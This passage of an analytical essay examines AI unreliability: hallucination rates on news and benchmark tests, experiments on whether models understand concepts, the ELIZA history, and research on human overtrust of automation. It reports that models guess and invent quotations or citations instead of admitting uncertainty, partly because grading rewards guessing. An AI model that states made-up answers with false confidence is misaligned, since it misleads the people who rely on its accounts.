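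The claim about grading is less secure than the mathematics. The paper shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual rules, but it does not train models under both sets of rules to measure how much the rules matter. The remedy also works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy, since a model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will state it under either set of rules. This may be a real obstacle. In a chart the paper reproduces, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

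A model that always says "I don't know" is not very useful either, as Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, said on a podcast. Vempala warned IBM's interviewer that softening the penalty for "I don't know" during pretraining could have unwanted side effects. These points don't justify the present grading, but they mean that a developer has to decide how many useful answers to give up for each falsehood avoided, and the right number is surely different for a doctor than for someone settling a bet.

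### How often models get facts wrong

Published error rates range from a few per cent to more than 90%, largely because the tests count different things. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they rated. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included giving no source or citing one that did not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. Random Lengths News may have based its claim that AI summaries are wrong about half the time on the 45% figure, which includes answers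 whose only significant problem was something other than accuracy, such as sourcing.

The accuracy problems included out-of-date facts and hallucinations, such as invented quotations from a trade union and a city council. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on April 21. Answers to simple, settled questions had fewer problems. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

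The BBC had run a smaller version of the study about six months before. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough, since it rests on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants the first time. The assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% across all the broadcasters compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Right-or-nothing grading would encourage this behaviour, though the assistants' growing use of web search may also explain it.

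HalluHard, by Swiss and German researchers, is a much harder benchmark. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. An answer fails if a source it cites does not exist or does not support the model's claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, hallucinating in about 30% of cases with web search and 60% without it. Without search, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

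On the research questions, web search cut Claude's rate of false references from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims that their sources did not support fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. These unsupported claims are harder to catch than false references, because a reader who clicks the link and finds a real paper may well stop there.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, measures hallucination as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are questions where the model said that it did not know. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, lists hallucination rates of 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model answered 60 questions out of 100 correctly, a rate of 86% would mean about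 34 wrong answers and six replies of "I don't know".

By November 2026 the best figure was far lower. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4.2% on an updated version of the test, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) also reports that benchmarks rank it as the model least likely to hallucinate. Both are news reports, and the June and November figures come from different versions of the test, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But if 4.2% means the same thing as the earlier rates, a model that answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly would now give about two wrong answers and reply "I don't know" to the other 38.

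That would be a large improvement even if the model answered no more questions correctly than before, because a person who gets "I don't know" can look elsewhere. It would also support Vempala's view that further training can remove most hallucinations of this kind. But the June figures suggest that greater ability does not automatically bring this improvement. By the blog's account, Fable 5 was stronger overall than GLM-5.2, but it was much more likely to make up an answer when it lacked the right one.

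## Missing understanding or missing reliability

Engineers can explain the sepsis model's false alarms and DeepSeek's invented birthdays without asking whether either system understood anything. But many proponents of the incompetence argument attribute such errors to a single fault, a lack of understanding. If they are right, machines will keep failing in new situations until someone builds one that understands. If the systems are only unreliable, engineers may be able to fix them one at a time.

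Understanding and reliability can come apart:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands** | A rested accountant adding up a short bill | A surgeon at the end of a 30-hour shift |
| **Does not understand** | A pocket calculator | The program that takes a portable X-ray machine's mark as a sign of pneumonia |

Reliability should decide who does some jobs. An office can safely use a calculator that doesn't understand arithmetic, and a hospital shouldn't let an unreliable surgeon operate, even one who understands the operation. But the calculator's designers knew every kind of sum it would have to do. Nobody can list in advance everything that a self-driving car or a medical chatbot will encounter, so understanding might matter in those systems.

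### Why understanding might matter

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out the characters it specifies, and passes back answers a native speaker would accept. Searle doesn't understand Chinese, and he argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. One well-known reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not.

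The Chinese room does little to support the incompetence argument, whether or not Searle is right about understanding. He stipulates that the room gives good answers, as a calculator does. The thought experiment may show that a machine could lack understanding, but it gives no reason to expect mistakes.

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made an argument that does predict mistakes. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning, which connects those marks to what a speaker wants to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and starts to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough. But when the other islander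 is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

A real language model has been trained on a lot of text about bears and sticks, so it could probably handle this request. The more general worry is that a system can't cope with cases nobody foresaw unless it has a world model, an internal representation of how things work. For example, a driver can work out how to treat a flooded road the first time she sees one if she knows what water does to brakes and engines, but not if she has only memorised which roads are safe.

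### Why it might not

Dennett called the opposite possibility "competence without comprehension". Termites, for example, build elaborate mounds without knowing anything about architecture. In his 2015 essay, he says that whether IBM's Watson can think is "beside the point" if it diagnoses patients better than doctors do. He also recalls that some early AI researchers wanted to get a job done by any method that worked. Others wanted to simulate human thought, and would have considered a program that made recognisably human mistakes a triumph. A hospital buying a diagnostic program only needs it to work, whatever its method.

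A person harmed by an error has little reason to care whether it came from a lack of understanding or a lack of reliability. A patient whose sepsis alert never comes is no better off if the program understood sepsis but made a slip.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that understanding often means knowing how to do something, and that people also solve many practical problems by relying on past experience. This makes it easier to say that machines understand. But if understanding a task just means being able to do it, a lack of understanding cannot explain why a machine does it badly.

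Even specialists disagree about what "understanding" means. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) surveyed the arguments over whether language models understand language, and the situations it describes, in a humanlike way. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they did not define the term themselves and concluded that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", since a machine's might differ from a person's. If so, a machine could handle some unfamiliar cases well and fail at others that any person would find easy.

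### Explaining a concept and using it

Mullainathan, who warned in 2015 about machines operating outside the conditions they handle well, co-wrote two experimental papers on this question. The first is *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). Teachers trust exams because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can expose most misunderstandings. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. But a machine that misunderstands in ways no person does might pass the exam and still be unable to use what it was tested on. The paper names this after Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors.

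"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time both at writing an example and at editing one. The paper reports a 55% failure rate for judging whether an example fits the concept, but on a scale where guessing scores 100%, so the models were actually wrong about 27% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

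The study did not measure a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is convincing, but others are less clear. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and plenty of people who can define the sunk-cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a particular post commits it.

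The results also don't show that models fail because they lack understanding. The study counts a model as understanding a concept only if it judges every case of it correctly. By that definition, failing to use a concept is a lack of understanding, so it can't also be the effect of one. Premise 1 needs only the simpler finding that a model's good explanation of a concept was weak evidence that it could do the task.

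### Planets and board games

To find out whether a lack of understanding causes failures, researchers have to measure the two separately. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

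Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict the forces. The researchers gave the network they were testing the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on the predictions of a simple method that had the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

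In a smaller test, they gave three commercial language models a list of a planet's positions, with the force given at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions were also poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to infer that the problem involved physics.

Vafa and colleagues also claimed a general link between world models and success at new tasks. They trained five types of network to predict moves in the board game Othello. They scored each network on whether it treated identical boards alike and told different boards apart, then trained it to answer new questions, such as which colour had more pieces. They reported a "strong correlation" of 0.46 to 0.97 between these scores and performance on the new questions.

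The published correlations have no plus or minus sign, though. Recalculating the accuracy correlations from the paper's own figures and formula gives almost exactly the published sizes, but all three are negative, meaning the networks that seemed to have better world models tended to do worse on the new questions. Much of this comes from one network with no prior training on Othello, which got an enormous score because it treated nearly all boards as different. The correlations stay negative without it.

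The transformer's Othello results are easier to interpret. Learning to predict moves did not improve its world-model scores, which went from 0.71 to 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and from 0.84 to 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Yet its accuracy at saying which colour had more pieces rose from 75% to 96%. The Othello results therefore do not support the idea that a network without a world model will fail at new tasks, though the planet results do.

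Seven months later, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the planetary failure was avoidable. The original network received positions as numbered bins, 7,000 for each coordinate, and had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates directly and added small errors during training so that it learned to recover from its own errors. They also varied how many past positions the network received. Its internal activity closely tracked the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits, when it received 100 positions, and tracked the gravitational force almost perfectly when it received only two.

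But the network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the Newtonian network, even though the Newtonian network was closer to understanding gravity. The ellipse-fitting network used many past positions, which made it less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network could handle situations very different from its training data.

### The Tower of Hanoi

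A dispute in 2025 concerned reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested such models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which take 255. Giving models the solution method in the prompt did not help. The study suggested that current approaches may be reaching "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

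Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. One of the experiment's other puzzles, about ferrying people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the study had marked models as failing it. Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short to avoid printing very long lists of moves. When he asked several models for a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for a reliable estimate.

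Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible puzzles and the longest Hanoi problems, but defended their conclusion. They said that with eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255, long before a model could have run out of space. They also thought writing a program for such a famous puzzle proved little, and cited the Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools without understanding.

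Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and the early mistakes are good evidence that length limits do not explain every failure. But neither side established whether the models understood the puzzle. A person who could explain the method perfectly might still make a mistake while dictating 255 moves from memory. We would call that a lapse of concentration and put the person in the same cell of the table as the tired surgeon.

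*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, although individual models usually fail after five or six disks. The system splits the job into single moves and has several copies of a model vote on each one. A model that gets 99% of moves right has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of completing the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake. If three copies vote on every move and their errors are independent, the chance rises to about 74%, and more votes would raise it further.

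Voting made the system reliable without anyone settling whether it understood the puzzle. But voting works only when the copies make different mistakes. If every copy has learned the same shortcut, they will agree on a wrong answer.

### Newer results

Several papers from 2026 test whether reasoning models cope better with altered versions of familiar problems. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of what different people believe in a story. Small changes to such stories had caused GPT-3, an early language model, to make mistakes. Current models did better, but two of the changes still caused particular difficulty. The authors suspect that those two are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that the gains from reasoning were "selective, rather than universal".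 Reasoning helped models infer people's beliefs and intentions but gave no clear advantage in inferring their desires.

Extra knowledge can also cause mistakes. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected. One definition described a backup component that switches on when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the main component. According to the paper, the reasoning models filled in the missing words from their own knowledge and so overlooked the gap. The researchers selected these cases because the reasoning models had failed, so the number doesn't show that such models are worse overall. But a knowledgeable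 human editor might make the same mistake, and a lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain it.

### What premise 1 can claim

Even if the question of understanding stays open, premise 1 can still be the claim that deployed AI systems get some cases wrong, and that people cannot easily tell which ones from the systems' fluency or success on tests designed for humans. The failures described so far support that claim, and Searle and Dennett could both accept it.

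This version drops the prediction that machines will keep failing until they understand. Its defenders must show that a particular system is unreliable at a particular job, and check again whenever the system changes. Someone who wants to use the system can answer them with good test results on cases like those it will handle, without having to prove that it understands anything.

Cases that nobody thought to test are still the hard part. A trustworthy measure of a system's world model could help people spot problems in such cases before the first failure. The Othello results suggest that researchers do not have one yet.

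## Why people credit machines with understanding

It is hard to test whether a machine understands, but people who talk to one tend to decide quickly. Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), saw this happen with his chatbot ELIZA. He wrote it between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, and named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. Weizenbaum was sure that ELIZA understood nothing, which makes it a useful example of people supplying the understanding they see in a machine.

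### How ELIZA worked

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the program of that name in detail so that readers will stop being dazzled by it. ELIZA took its lines from a script, a set of rules that anyone could replace without changing the program. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions.

The program scanned each sentence for the script's keywords and swapped pronouns, so that "you" became "I". If it found several keywords, it started with the highest-ranked one. "Everybody" outranked "I", for example, because Weizenbaum thought that someone who says "everybody laughed at me" usually has a particular person in mind. Each keyword had a list of patterns, called decomposition rules. The program tried these in order until one matched and split the sentence into numbered parts. A reassembly rule then put one of the parts into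 a stock phrase.

Weizenbaum traces what happens when a user types "You are very helpful":

1. The program finds the keyword "you" and swaps the pronoun, which gives "I are very helpful".
2. The first pattern for this keyword needs the words "I remind you of", so it does not match.
3. The second pattern needs "I are", with any words before and after. It matches and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
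4. The first reassembly rule is "What makes you think I am", followed by part four. ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

Each time another sentence matches the same pattern, the program replies with the next stock phrase on its list. In the paper's sample conversation, the user types that the program is not very aggressive, and it asks what makes her think so. A few lines later she types that it is afraid of her, and it asks whether it pleases her to believe that. The two replies are the first and second items on the list, though a reader might take them for a therapist trying a new approach. The rules would work equally well on nonsense words.

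The sample conversation with ELIZA ends with what looks like an insight. Near the start, the user types "my boyfriend made me come here". At the end she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. "Bullies" contains no keyword, so the program printed one of the rewritten copies it had stored of her earlier sentences containing "my". Weizenbaum pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that this was the only real continuity in the conversation, because every other reply depended only on the line before it.

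Joseph Weizenbaum had his chatbot ELIZA play a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

### What its users did

Weizenbaum told the best-known story about ELIZA in the 1967 paper. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Some retellings add that she was outraged to learn he could read the records of her conversations, but he does not mention this in either of his papers from the 1960s. His 1976 book has a similar story, but about users in general, who accused him of spying when he proposed to examine their conversations.

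The secretary's request for privacy is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum thought it showed how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding", but people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum makes a stronger claim, that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He doesn't report how many people this was or what they had been told beforehand. According to his 1967 paper, new users were usually told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of that role. When they did, the replies quickly got worse. The smooth conversations therefore show what ELIZA could do with a cooperative partner.

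*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to be a platform for studying how people interpret machines, not a chatbot. The evidence includes the 1966 paper's list of possible experiments, such as making the replies steadily worse to find the point at which people stop believing in them. Weizenbaum never ran these experiments. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study conversation, and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel became interested in how people worked to make sense of a chatbot's replies, but he never published this research. The original program was lost for more than 50 years. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team found the code in Weizenbaum's archives and ran it again on an emulator, software that imitates the old computer.

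Shrager also points out that ELIZA's users made an ordinary mistake. People constantly fill in what others mean, and could not converse otherwise. Weizenbaum told the historian Pamela McCorduck that guests at a cocktail party often give suitable replies to remarks they have not really understood.

This tendency to credit a program with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum's two papers do not use the term, and it is unclear who coined it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter helped popularise the term in a 1995 book, where he warned that the effect was very hard to get rid of.

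### How programmers mislead themselves

Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". If he was right, the people who build AI should be the least likely to credit it with understanding it lacks.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that AI researchers were fooling themselves by giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains that such a name describes what the programmer would like the code to do rather than what it does. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he was supposed to prove, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (McDermott, quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, to see whether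 the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples. Some programs represented knowledge about emotions by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program works exactly as before, but nobody would be tempted to say that it knows what happiness is.

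Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, noticed his own habit of describing machines in psychological terms. He found the terms convenient for explaining how a machine carried digits in addition, but he meant only mechanical action.

McDermott's test is still useful. The name "reasoning model" suggests that the model reasons. Someone told only that it writes out intermediate steps will want to know whether the steps improve the answers. Often they do, but the evidence comes from tests, not the name. His complaint also casts doubt on the hope, shared by Bundy and others, that explaining AI better to the public would stop people expecting too much of it. The programmers McDermott criticized were misled by the names in their programs even though they had written the code themselves.

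### Weizenbaum's quarrel with Colby

Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on his earlier programming work, wanted to treat patients with conversational programs. In 1967 Weizenbaum objected only that technical problems would delay this for a very long time. He added that psychotherapy was not his field.

By 1976, when Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his objection was moral. Colby hoped that a single computer could serve many patients in hospitals that were short of therapists. Weizenbaum replied that one person can help another with emotional problems only by sharing in the experience of them, which a machine cannot do. The book distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation that can in principle be programmed. Choosing takes judgment, which draws on emotion and experience as well as calculation. Weizenbaum accepted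 that AI might be possible but held that computers should never make important decisions because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

Weizenbaum's objection to therapy programs differs from the incompetence argument. If good trials showed that a program's patients recovered as often as those of human therapists, someone worried only about incompetence would have little reason to keep it from similar patients, but Weizenbaum would still object. The incompetence argument also applies to a badly tested program that schedules buses, about which Weizenbaum would have no special complaint.

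Colby's case for machine therapy is strongest when the patient would otherwise get no treatment. Trials could prove Weizenbaum wrong if he meant that therapy cannot work unless the therapist shares the patient's experience. But if he meant that machine therapy is wrong even when it works, he needed to explain why such a patient should go without it.

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper is closer to the incompetence argument. He observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output and, like ELIZA's users, had to judge how far to believe it. Since a program could so easily seem to understand, he reasoned, it might just as easily seem to have judgment worth believing. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote, and he called for research on what makes people believe a machine.

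### Measuring what people believe

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports one such study, of 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, which chatbot users do not normally see.

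They then used the AUC, as the sepsis studies did, to compare how well the two kinds of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and type of question | Answers correct | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
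| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure, so even someone who knew its usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions cannot explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at it.

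In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident that an answer was right when the explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version. Participants seem to have taken length as a sign of accuracy, much as ELIZA's users took a well-formed question as a sign of attention.

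The wording of doubt also had a large effect. People trusted answers worded "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence. In these, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. Because this was a reanalysis, it doesn't show that people would react the same way to a chatbot that always expressed doubt accurately.

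Weizenbaum had proposed a similar remedy. He wrote that ELIZA's aim had to change from concealing misunderstanding to revealing it, and by 1967 he had a version that revealed it. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program first asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle. The user typed "no", and the program asked about a sphere.

But a model that admits doubt protects people only to a limited extent. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Wording that better matched the model's confidence did not improve their answers, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to correct it.

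### Whether it is still a mistake

People who thought ELIZA understood them were wrong, but it is less obvious that people who think the same of a current language model are. Current models can answer detailed questions about a long document. Shrager's 2024 claim that language models were "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once a conversation took a new direction or referred back to something earlier was an exaggeration then and is false of current models.

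Weizenbaum's own standards weaken the comparison with ELIZA. In 1966 he said that the crucial test of understanding was the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told, not to keep a conversation going. For example, if a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a better ELIZA should infer that he may be widowed or divorced. Language models can now do this easily. In 1967 he added that no test of understanding is absolutely reliable, and that people understand one another only well enough for a given purpose. By that standard, a model that summarises a contract correctly has understood it well enough for that purpose.

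Explaining how a program works can lead people to underrate it. Weizenbaum noticed that an observer who learns how a program works tends to stop seeing it as intelligent and start seeing it as a curiosity. Observers who judged ELIZA this way were right. But someone who dismisses a language model because it "only predicts words" can't tell from that description how often its answers are correct.

If models do understand some things, the ELIZA effect is no longer a good name for every case of overtrust. A lawyer who has watched a model summarise ten contracts correctly has real evidence of its ability, which ELIZA's users never had. She goes wrong if she then assumes it will be as good at finding relevant court cases. People make that inference about each other all the time, and it usually works, because a colleague who can do the first job can generally do the second. In experiments by Mancoridis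 and colleagues, models explained concepts correctly and then misapplied them, which suggests that the inference is much less safe with a machine. The lawyer needs to know how often the model gets court cases wrong, and telling her that it doesn't really understand contracts would not help her much.

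## How overtrust turns errors into harm

A lawyer who believes in a court case that a chatbot invented harms nobody until she cites it. In general, an incompetent machine does damage only when someone acts on its output, or when an institution has connected it to something that acts automatically. Slogans about stupid machines usually leave this step out. They blame the machine's errors, but the harm also depends on how much work people give the machine and how many of its errors they catch. A simple model shows how these fit together:

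uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × share of errors not caught

Suppose an insurance office uses a program to decide 1,000 claims a month, and it gets 10% of them wrong. The staff know it is unreliable, so they check carefully and catch 90 of the 100 errors. The office then buys a program that is wrong only 1% of the time. The managers are so pleased that they give it 10,000 claims a month, and the staff stop looking closely and catch only 20 of its 100 errors. The number of errors that reach customers rises from 10 to 80 a month.

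| | Decisions | Error rate | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| New program, same use and checking | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| New program, careless checking | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 8 |
| New program, more use | 10,000 | 1% | 90% | 10 |
| New program, more use and careless checking | 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 80 |

In this example, the damage rises only when careless checking and extra claims happen together. With careless checking but no extra claims, the new program still does slightly better than the old one, and with extra claims but careful checking it does equally well.

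Even in the last row, the office may not have made a mistake. The share of claims that end in an uncaught error has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. If clerks used to decide the other 9,000 claims and made more than 70 uncaught errors a month on them, customers are better off overall. A better machine can therefore do more damage than a worse one and still be an improvement on the people it replaced.

The model also treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. Its main weakness, though, is the assumption that checking gets worse as machines get better, which needs evidence.

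### Why checking lapses

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why people struggle to supervise automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched for trouble. Research on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who rarely control the plant also lose the skill to do so, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. And managers had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, but they still asked the operator to judge whether it was doing the job properly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

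Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured part of this problem in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Their volunteers did a simplified baggage-screening task, looking for a target among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If the insurance staff missed errors at the same rates, the old program would leave 16 uncaught errors (1,000 × 10% × 16%) and the new one 30 (10,000 × 1% × 30%). The total could therefore nearly double even if no one became as careless as the staff in the table. Part of the effect came from haste, though. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a response they had just made.

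Unlike those experiments, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how people respond to a machine's advice. Students monitored gauges during a simulated flight while doing other tasks. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid told students to do something that the gauges contradicted, they did it about two-thirds of the time.

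Automation bias takes two forms. People follow a machine's wrong advice, and they assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning. The second is harder to guard against because there is no output to check. For example, a hospital can review every sepsis alert and still miss the patients with sepsis who never triggered one.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. The more of a job the automation did, the better people performed while it worked, and the worse they tended to perform when it failed. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer when a system went from helping people analyse information to choosing what to do. People who no longer choose the action have less reason to keep track of the situation.

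Many experiments of this kind use students and simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the same trade-off. Long training and a good view of the plant may protect people, as Bainbridge hoped, but few offices that buy a chatbot give their staff comparable training.

The best-known demonstration of overtrust is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it first went into the wrong room and turned in circles. Then smoke filled the hallway, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an exit the participants had not used. All 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in, including those who had just seen it get lost. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to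 a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the door they knew.

The main result is weaker evidence of overtrust than it sounds. The exit was real, and someone who sees a robot labelled as an emergency guide can reasonably assume that it was programmed with the building's layout. The participants had also come to a university for a study about robots, so some may have guessed that the emergency was part of it. The dark room is better evidence, but only six people faced it.

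### Professionals who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether expertise protects radiologists from overtrusting AI. The researchers showed 27 radiologists a series of mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the ratings wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when the "AI" was wrong |
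|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

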